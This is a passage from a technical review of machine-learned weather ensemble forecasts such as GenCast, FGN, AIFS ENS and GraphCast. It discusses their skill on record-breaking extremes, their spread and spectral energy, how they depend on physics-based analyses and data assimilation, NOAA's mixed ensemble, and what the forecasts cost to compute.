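Gupta and colleagues ran a true ensemble in only one experiment, with 32 GenCast members for each of two cyclones that struck India in May 2021, Tauktae and Yaas. Seven days before landfall, GenCast's forecasts suggested that neither storm would reach India. Four days before, they were better than the IFS ENS forecasts. At every stage the GenCast tracks lay closer together than the IFS ENS tracks. Differences in surface wind energy between members hardly grew with lead time in GenCast but grew rapidly in IFS ENS. Tracks that all miss India are overconfident when both storms land there, but two storms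 are too few to show whether GenCast's cyclone tracks usually have too little spread.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A network trained on a few decades of weather may fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its archive. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Science Advances* using events after 2017 that broke the local heat, cold and wind records in ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast too few records and made them too mild, compared with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Their errors also grew with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural difficulty in extrapolating.

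Two studies from October 2026 reached a very different result with probabilistic models. The table gives the main findings of Wessel and colleagues on record heat over land in 2022. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The second and third columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times up to five days.

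| Ensemble | Brier score for record heat, gain over raw IFS ENS | Records forecast for each one observed | Observed records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS ENS | – | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| IFS ENS with EMOS | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 1.05 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some heat records entirely, because days when a record fell tend to be days when the outcome was at the hot end of the forecast. Missing 9 per cent of records is therefore not in itself a fault, but missing 39 per cent or more very probably is. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every IFS ENS member even in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles still gave such heat a substantial probability.

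Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also tested cold and wind in *Beyond the record*. They compared four learned ensembles (FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) with IFS ENS on a 1.5-degree land grid in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the old record. This version replaces any ensemble member or outcome below the record with the record itself, then scores as usual.

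Suppose the record is 40 °C and three members forecast 38, 39 and 42 °C. Values below the record are raised to 40 °C, so the forecasts become 40, 40 and 42 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the ordinary formula then gives a score of 1.89 °C. If it reaches only 37 °C, which is also raised to 40 °C, the score is 0.22 °C. An ensemble with no member above 40 °C would have scored 3 °C in the first case and zero in the second. The score therefore penalises both missed records and false alarms.

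Two days ahead, all four learned ensembles beat IFS ENS on this score, by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. By day ten, the gains were 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than IFS ENS at two days, but GenCast-mini was 29 per cent worse. At longer range, U-Cast and FGN lost their advantage for the most extreme winds. Ten days ahead, FGN forecast winds far beyond the old record about five times as often as they occurred.

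### Why the studies disagree

The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues tested deterministic networks, which forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the correct forecast for a given day is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The record then has a 16 per cent chance of being broken. A network that outputs the correct mean of 38 °C on every such day never forecasts a record, so it forecasts too few.

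Its errors on record days also grow with the margin by which the record is broken. When the temperature passes 40 °C on such a day, it averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast is 3.1 °C too low on average. When it passes 42 °C, it averages 42.7 °C and the forecast is 4.7 °C too low. Errors that grow in this way are therefore not evidence that a network cannot extrapolate, as both October studies argue.

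This does not fully explain why the physics-based forecast did better. A single run drawn from the same distribution exceeds 40 °C as often as it should, so it forecasts the right number of records. But on any given day it is as likely to fall below 38 °C as above it, so on record days it is also 3.1 °C too low on average, and its squared error is larger than that of the mean. If the two forecasts were equally good, the physics-based one should predict the intensity of records no better.

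For temperature, much of the remaining difference seems to come from the choice of reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of the deterministic comparison for 2020, scoring the same forecasts of the same record heat and cold events against two references. Two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had smaller errors than ECMWF's forecast when the reference was ERA5, but ECMWF's forecast was best when the reference was ECMWF's own operational analysis.

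For observed wind records, ECMWF's forecast had smaller errors than the learned models at every lead time tested, whichever of the two references was used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is strongest here, although the learned models did better against ERA5 in cases where both forecasts had predicted a record. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds, which may also have made the learned models' winds too light.

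The choice of reference affects the probabilistic results too. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, IFS ENS beat operational GenCast and FGN on the Brier score for records at three days, though not at three and a half. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat IFS ENS against ERA5 in 2020 but did worst of all against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same sensitivity in ordinary temperature scores. FGN had been trained on the operational analysis, and against that reference it was 31 per cent better than IFS ENS at two days, while the other three ensembles were 43 to 61 per cent worse.

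Station data provide a more independent test, since no learned model in these tests trained on them directly. Against 5,778 stations, FGN improved the Brier score for record heat by 10 per cent at three days and 19 per cent at three and a half days, and GenCast improved it by 7 and 16 per cent. Both missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for IFS ENS. The learned models still have an advantage, but it is smaller than in the comparison with the operational analysis.

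Statistical correction explains part of the learned ensembles' advantage over IFS ENS. EMOS brought the share of missed records in IFS ENS down to that of the learned models, so much of the raw ensemble's problem was bias and lack of spread. FGN and GenCast receive a similar correction in training, because their loss compares them with the same analysis later used to verify them. However, the corrected IFS ENS still had a worse Brier score than the learned models, and it forecast record heat 39 per cent too often. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same recalibration to several single forecasts, including ECMWF's. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. Even the deterministic networks therefore contained useful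 information about extremes that their smooth output did not show directly.

A model can score better on records without forecasting the records themselves any better. At two days, about 99 per cent of FGN's gain over IFS ENS on the heat-record score came from days when no record was broken, because FGN raised fewer false alarms. On days when a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3 per cent worse than that of IFS ENS. The gain on the heat-record score grew to more than 55 per cent for heat at least two local standard deviations above the old record, but IFS ENS had forecast such heat eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, and there were only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. For extreme cold, however, FGN roughly halved the error on the events that happened.

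Fewer false alarms are useful to anyone who pays to protect against heat, but these results cover only single grid points at fixed hours in one year. A new local record may also resemble training data from other places, so forecasting one does not prove that the network can extrapolate to unprecedented conditions.

### Spread and energy at different scales

Good scores at single points don't show whether members differ from each other as real atmospheric states do. Chen and colleagues compared 50-member, five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021 by four probabilistic models, including version 1 of AIFS ENS, with those of IFS ENS. They broke down the 500 hPa wind by wavelength.

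The learned ensembles represented spread well at large scales. At wavelengths of 4,000 and 40,000 kilometres, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began with less difference kinetic energy (DKE) than IFS ENS, as expected when every member starts from the same state. Their DKE caught up within about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. GenCast's DKE was similar to that of IFS ENS from its first output, at 12 hours.

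Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale spread. Only their NeuralGCM results support this, because the other three models' spread at 400 kilometres started near its maximum.

Some of the models had a separate problem with the energy in each member's wind. In IFS ENS, waves shorter than about 800 kilometres lost energy over four and a half days, and NeuralGCM lost some too. FourCastNet 3 stayed roughly level, with an artificial peak near 400 kilometres, while GenCast and AIFS ENS gained energy at the shortest wavelengths. Chen and colleagues suggest that GenCast and AIFS ENS may gain energy because they use independent random numbers, whereas the other two models use smooth random maps. That is plausible, but the four models differ in many other ways.

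Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, found the same excess in a larger sample, a year of GenCast forecasts for 2021 at the height of the jet stream. From the first forecast step, GenCast's energy levelled off at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres instead of continuing to fall. The plateau appeared in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS.

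The researchers then split the wind into a part that rotates and a part that spreads out or converges. At these scales the rotating part should be stronger, but in GenCast the two were equally strong, as they are in random noise. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, lead author Hisu Kim suggests that the plateau may be diffusion noise left in the forecast.

Chen and colleagues interpret the energy loss in physics-based forecasts as a sign of energy moving to larger scales, while the article on Kim's study attributes it to dissipation. A change in energy at one wavelength cannot show where the energy went. IFS ENS members also start with extra small-scale noise from the perturbed analyses, and the model may just be removing this noise. The evidence for unrealistic small-scale wind in GenCast is therefore stronger than the evidence about how energy moves between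 scales.

The studies also disagree about the largest waves. Kim and colleagues found that GenCast's spread grows too weakly at planetary scales, whereas Chen and colleagues found realistic growth. A year of forecasts is stronger evidence than forecasts from a single date, but the studies used different heights, and each map contains only a few planetary waves.

Despite its title, Kim and colleagues' study does not test the butterfly effect as Selz and Craig define it. When each GenCast member receives its own noise, the members soon differ by about as much as today's forecasts do, and the growth of differences that large depends mostly on weather systems. To study the much smaller differences behind the butterfly effect, Selz and Craig had to give every GenCast member the same noise. They did the same with the ensemble version of NeuralGCM and found no significant difference from the deterministic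 version.

The missing butterfly effect probably does little harm to today's forecasts on most days. Weak growth of ordinary-sized differences at planetary scales would be more serious, because every forecast beyond the first few days depends on how those differences grow.

### Which defects a user would notice

The small-scale noise hardly affects ordinary scores because those scales contain so little energy. If energy falls as $n^{-3}$, waves shorter than 400 kilometres hold about 1 per cent of the energy of all waves shorter than 4,000 kilometres. Doubling the energy of the waves under 400 kilometres would raise the wind spread from all waves under 4,000 kilometres by about half a per cent, which is too small for a CRPS comparison to detect.

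Short waves contribute a larger share of the wind's squared gradient than of its energy. The squared gradient is proportional to $n^2$ times the energy, so it falls only as $n^{-1}$, and on a quarter-degree grid these waves supply nearly half of it. This is why Kim and colleagues could see the noise clearly in maps of the energy gradient, where GenCast produced a broad speckled pattern instead of the thin, sharp edges the jet stream should have. Someone forecasting aircraft turbulence along the jet, or starting a finer regional model from these fields, would probably notice the noise, but someone reading off the chance of frost in a town would not.

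Other defects do affect the forecasts that users rely on. AIFS makes cyclones too weak, which would affect an estimate of wind damage even when its track is better than that of the IFS. Forecasting too little heavy rain over India or the Alps lowers the predicted chance of a flood. Statistical correction at stations fixes much of the bias and lack of spread in near-surface wind, but only where there are enough past observations to fit the correction.

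GenCast's ensemble spread may grow too little at planetary scales. Large waves contain most of the variance in 500 hPa height, so a serious shortage of spread at those scales should have lowered GenCast's spread-skill ratio for that variable at long range. The ratio stayed close to 1, so the shortage is probably small, or excess spread at shorter wavelengths offsets it. Computing the ratio separately for each wavelength, over many forecasts, would show which explanation is right.

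## Which parts of the ensemble still come from physics-based systems

Learned ensembles now produce the long forecasts, but each one still starts from an analysis that a weather centre makes with a physics-based model. To need nothing more from physics-based systems, they would have to replace perturbed starting states with noise inside the network and use a network for the short forecasts in data assimilation.

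### How the learned ensembles start

According to a thread on ECMWF's user forum, *AIFS ensemble model*, each member of AIFS ENS version 1 started from the same state as the IFS ENS member with the same number, interpolated to the coarser grid. The control started from the unperturbed analysis but received noise like every other member. In version 2, every member starts from the control analysis. ECMWF still labels 50 members "perturbed", but the label now seems to refer only to the noise.

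Google DeepMind's researchers tried four ways of starting GenCast, and *GenCast* compares them.

| Starting states | Result |
|---|---|
| The same two ERA5 states for every member | Worked fairly well |
| Members of ERA5's own ensemble of data assimilations | Too little spread, and half the resolution of ERA5 |
| ERA5 plus the differences between those members and their mean | Best beyond the shortest lead times |
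| The same, plus smooth random noise | Worse, except with the faintest noise |

The researchers chose the third method. ERA5's ensemble has only ten members, so in a 50-member forecast several members must start from the same perturbation and diverge through GenCast's noise. The researchers left out singular vectors, mainly because these were not easy to get for ERA5. The operational GenCast and FGN that Wessel and colleagues tested started from ECMWF's operational analyses, so both models depended on the same assimilation system as ECMWF's own ensembles.

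### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The learned noise already covers part of the analysis error, so an ensemble that also perturbs its starting states can count that error twice. The excess spread depends strongly on the size of the perturbations. The table extends the earlier idealised case, in which differences grow by half at each step, and gives the ratio of spread to error measured against the true state.

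| Starting perturbations, relative to the analysis error | After 1 step | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Half | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Equal | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| One and a half times | 1.57 | 1.61 |

Halving the perturbations corrects much of the early shortfall in spread and makes the later spread only 7 per cent too large. When forecasts are scored against analyses, this calculation implies that using no perturbations is best, but GenCast did better with them. The calculation assumes a perfectly trained network, whereas GenCast's own noise may have been slightly too weak. The perturbations also reflect how good the day's analysis is.

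ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows excess spread in version 1 for 850 hPa temperature between days two and eight. Double counting is one possible cause. Lang and colleagues suspect the singular vectors, which AIFS-CRPS probably doesn't need because its errors are smaller.

Two of their results favour the singular vectors over double counting as the main cause. The excess appeared outside the tropics, where ECMWF computes most of the singular vectors, while in the tropics the learned ensemble had less spread than IFS ENS after the first few days. Double counting should affect both regions. Lang and colleagues also ran 46-day forecasts with perturbations from ERA5's ensemble but no singular vectors. Spread and error then agreed at all lead times for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain and wind that travels east through the tropics over a month or two. This is weaker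 evidence, because a forecast of such a slow pattern weeks ahead depends little on the initial perturbations. In early tests, resizing the perturbations also improved reliability, which fits either explanation.

A comparison with version 2 cannot isolate the effect of the starting states, because ECMWF changed the loss function and parts of the network at the same time.

The control in version 1 is a cleaner test, since it differed from the other members only in its initial conditions. ECMWF estimates that it was ahead of them by perhaps 6 to 12 hours of forecast time. Some lead is unavoidable in any ensemble, because perturbing the best available analysis usually moves it further from the truth. Whether the perturbed members lost more accuracy than they should have depends on the spread of the whole ensemble, which was too large.

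Alet and colleagues report that FGN's spread-skill ratio is close to 1 at all lead times, whereas GenCast's is slightly further from 1 over the first five to seven days. AIFS ENS version 1 therefore has the largest known misfit.

### Training with perturbed starts

A developer could avoid double counting by perturbing the starting states during training, so that the network learns to add only the missing spread. ECMWF did this in an early version of its model. In *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, Alexe, Lang and colleagues describe training four members at a time from different ERA5 starting states and report well-calibrated forecasts on a one-degree grid. The later AIFS-CRPS returned to a single analysis for all members.

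Lang and colleagues give arguments for and against training on perturbed initial states. It should help the network distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. But the ensemble of data assimilations samples the analysis error imperfectly, and perturbed states have different statistical properties from the analysis, which could harm a forecast that uses its own output as input.

In the idealised case, a network that starts from the analysis needs noise with a variance of 1.75 at each step. If its members instead start with a perturbation variance of 0.5, that grows to 1.125 in one step, so the noise has to supply only 0.625. Later steps need the full 1.75 again, because each new analysis in the training data brings in new observations. The network would therefore have to add less noise in its first step than in later ones, which the first-step marker in AIFS-CRPS makes possible. If the starting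 variance exceeds about 0.78, the perturbations alone produce too much spread after one step, and adding noise cannot reduce it.

### Spread from the start and spread from the network

Two ensembles can have equal spread but cover different outcomes. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) separated two sources of uncertainty in tropical cyclone forecasts by comparing an ensemble whose members differed in their starting state with one whose members differed through the learned model. The learned-model ensemble generally had the larger spread at lead times of 6 to 120 hours.

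In forecasts of Typhoon Mawar from 26 May 2023, the members with perturbed starts stayed closer to the real track than the learned-model members and showed the storm's eastward turn earlier. Their starting states contained different versions of the large-scale winds that steered the storm. The learned-model members covered a wider range of intensities and did better on central pressure at some lead times. Mawar is a single storm, but the result is physically plausible, since intensity depends more than track does on processes missing from the network's input.

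In a toy experiment, *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) trained noise-driven models on Lorenz's two-timescale equations, then started all members of each ensemble from the same slightly wrong state. The spread was much the same as with perfect starts. Learned noise does not grow on days when the analysis is poor, unless the weather itself contains some sign of the error.

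### When the analysis changes

Changes in the system that produces a learned ensemble's starting state also affect its forecasts. AIFS version 1 had errors up to 20 per cent larger in near-surface temperature when it started from the IFS analyses of May 2026, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Version 2 still loses a little accuracy for Arctic temperatures, probably because the five and a half months of test analyses in its training included little winter sea ice.

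*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes blobs of rain that AIFS Single produced far from any weather system after an earlier change to the soil moisture in ECMWF's analyses. The network had learned an unphysical link from soil moisture to rain. ECMWF corrected the analyses and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture. For an ensemble, this kind of fault is worse than added noise because every member starts from the same soil moisture and makes the same mistake.

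### Learned models inside data assimilation

Even when every forecast member starts from one analysis, ECMWF still needs its ensemble of data assimilations, because it uses the differences between that ensemble's members to decide how much weight the main analysis gives to the previous short forecast at each location. A network could replace the physics-based model in that ensemble only if its short forecasts diverge correctly.

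The ensemble Kalman filter shows why. It runs an ensemble of short forecasts and compares them with new observations. Suppose that a weather balloon measures a temperature $T_o$ where the ensemble mean is $\bar{T}$. The filter changes the ensemble-mean value of any nearby variable $x$ by

$$\Delta x = \frac{\text{cov}(x, T)}{\text{var}(T) + r^2}\,(T_o - \bar{T})$$

where $r$ is the typical error of the observation and the variance and covariance run over the members. Take an observation 1 °C warmer than the forecast, with an error of 1 °C. If the ensemble spread is also 1 °C, the filter raises the temperature by 0.5 °C. If a network has damped the spread to 0.5 °C, the filter raises it by only 0.2 °C. The covariance decides what happens to the wind, so a network that distorts the relation between temperature and wind spreads the error to variables that nobody measured.

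The corrected members start the next short forecasts, usually six hours long, and the cycle repeats. A shortage of spread can worsen with each cycle, because the filter then gives little or no weight to observations that would have revealed the growing error.

In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) tested several deterministic networks on a hard version of this task. They assimilated only real surface pressure observations, so the filter had to infer everything else through covariances. The networks accumulated small-scale noise until the system diverged. Filtering out the small scales stabilised it, but errors stayed larger than with traditional models. In separate perturbation experiments, they traced the poor covariances to inaccurate error growth in the first hours of the forecast.

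Other attempts went better. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, one using FourCastNet, in which networks cycled stably for long periods on synthetic observations taken from a reanalysis. This is an easier test because the networks were trained on the same kind of data.

*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) used real observations of wind, temperature, humidity and surface pressure with ClimaX, a learned model from Microsoft. The system remained stable, but after April 2017 its errors rose and its spread declined at every setting the researchers used to restore spread. Errors tended to be larger when there were fewer observations, but the correlations were between −0.15 and −0.45, so the number of observations explains at most about a fifth of the variation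 in error.

### GraphCast's month in the loop

In November 2026, Toedtli and colleagues at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research tested the effect of changing only the model used for the ensemble. Their system makes one main analysis with MPAS, a physics-based model, and takes its covariances from a 20-member ensemble run beside it. After each assimilation, they shift the ensemble so that its mean matches the main analysis. They ran the system twice over the same 30 days of April and May 2018, once with an MPAS ensemble and once with a GraphCast ensemble, making a new analysis every six hours. Both runs assimilated balloon, aircraft and satellite observations, including microwave measurements.

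GraphCast kept about as much spread as MPAS for the whole month, though both ensembles had too little spread for their errors. The main six-hour forecasts were slightly closer to the American operational analyses when GraphCast supplied the covariances, especially in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. At 50 hPa, near the top of GraphCast's grid, they were clearly worse after two days, partly because the researchers had to extrapolate its fields upwards.

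Every assimilation shrinks the spread, and in a small ensemble the reduction is too large, so developers restore some of the spread, a step called inflation. One of the two methods used here moves the spread three quarters of the way back to its value before the assimilation, so if the observations cut it from 1.0 to 0.6, it returns to 0.9. Strong inflation can hide a network's failure to grow differences between ensemble members. Earlier learned systems needed more inflation than physics-based ones, but Toedtli and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and arrived at the same settings. Those matching settings are the best evidence so far that a deterministic network can maintain realistic spread from one analysis to the next.

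GraphCast's spread fell during the first two days, as Pangu-Weather's did on the first day, and then recovered. A likely explanation is that repeated six-hour forecasts work like the breeding of perturbations and leave mainly the differences that the network amplifies. Toedtli and colleagues did not investigate the initial drop.

The system still depended heavily on the physics-based model, MPAS, which produced the main forecast. Shifting the ensemble to the MPAS analysis stopped the ensemble mean from drifting. MPAS also ran for one minute after each GraphCast forecast to compute quantities needed for the assimilation, and American analyses supplied the soil, snow and sea-ice fields that GraphCast lacks. Toedtli and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the mean usually matters more than that of the covariances, so limiting GraphCast to the ensemble may explain part of its success.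 The 120-kilometre MPAS grid was also far coarser than those of the operational centres, which makes it a lenient benchmark.

### Forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF is also developing AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), a network that needs no analysis. Pinnington explains that it learns from past observations to forecast future ones, and that it can predict wind where there are no wind measurements by using relations learned from satellite data. Its errors fell with successive versions during 2025. Pinnington describes no ensemble version.

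Such an ensemble would in principle avoid double counting, because the network would learn the whole distribution of outcomes given the observations, without a separate step for the starting state. But its spread would need careful evaluation, because a network trained to predict measurements also learns instrument errors.

### NOAA's mixed ensemble

NOAA, the American weather agency, put a learned ensemble called AIGEFS into operation in December 2025. It has 31 members and uses a version of GraphCast that NOAA fine-tuned on its own analyses. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, AIGEFS starts from the states of GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble. HGEFS combines the 31 members of AIGEFS with the 31 of GEFS. NOAA (2025) reports that this 62-member ensemble outperforms both AIGEFS and GEFS on all major fields, including near-surface temperature and wind.

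Accounts differ on how AIGEFS compares with GEFS. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that its forecasts stay skillful 18 to 24 hours longer, while WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes the two as comparable in skill and notes that developers are still improving AIGEFS's ability to create a range of outcomes.

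Part of the mixture's gain comes from size. Even if both ensembles were perfect, going from 31 to 62 members would improve the CRPS by 1.6 per cent. The rest comes from combining different mistakes. Let each ensemble have spread $s$ and an error in its mean of typical size $\sigma$, with a correlation $\rho$ between the two errors. For large ensembles the equal mixture has

$$\text{error}^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{spread}^2 = s^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

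Averaging the two ensemble means cancels some of their error, and the distance between them adds spread. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error falls by 5 per cent and the ratio of spread to error changes as follows.

| Ratio in each ensemble | Ratio in the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.11 |

Pooling is therefore most useful when the individual ensembles are overconfident. Two slightly overconfident ensembles can make a reliable mixture, but two reliable ones make a mixture with too much spread.

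The two ensembles must also be about equally accurate. If the errors of their means have a correlation of 0.8, the mixture's mean is more accurate than the better ensemble's mean only if the other ensemble's error is less than 11 per cent larger. If errors grow by 20 per cent a day, adding an ensemble one day behind would improve the mean only if the correlation were below 0.65. The success of HGEFS is therefore more consistent with "comparable" skill than with one system leading by a full day, unless the two systems make largely independent errors. A reliable mixture could also have a better CRPS because of its spread, even when its mean does not improve.

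ECMWF publishes a physics-based ensemble and a learned one, AIFS ENS, each with 51 members, and does not pool the two. It considers the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system, and is exploring hybrid systems. Its learned cyclone forecasts do combine the 51 members of AIFS ENS with the one forecast of AIFS Single.

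### What the forecasts cost

Lang and colleagues report that one 15-day member of AIFS-CRPS on the quarter-degree grid takes four minutes on one GPU, including reading and writing the data. Alexe and colleagues report that one IFS ENS member takes about an hour on 96 CPUs. At four minutes per member, a 51-member learned ensemble uses 3.4 GPU-hours, and four runs a day use 13.6 GPU-hours.

Training takes more computing than daily use. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* reports a training time of about a week on 32 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours. Ignoring differences between processors, that is enough to run the model four times a day for more than a year. Producing ERA5, the reanalysis used for training, took far more. Pinnington's figures put ERA5, one high-resolution physics-based forecast and one learned forecast in the ratio 15 billion to 180,000 to 0.3. ERA5 therefore took about as much computing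 as 83,000 physics-based forecasts, although it serves many other purposes and every developer can reuse it.

NOAA's 16-day AIGEFS forecast takes about 9 per cent of the computing that GEFS needs at the same resolution, so HGEFS doubles the number of members for about 9 per cent more computing than GEFS alone. ECMWF has used the saving to run AIFS ENS four times a day. It has also released the model's weights, so a weather service with one suitable GPU can produce its own members. These savings don't reduce the resources needed to observe the atmosphere or produce the analysis from which the members start.
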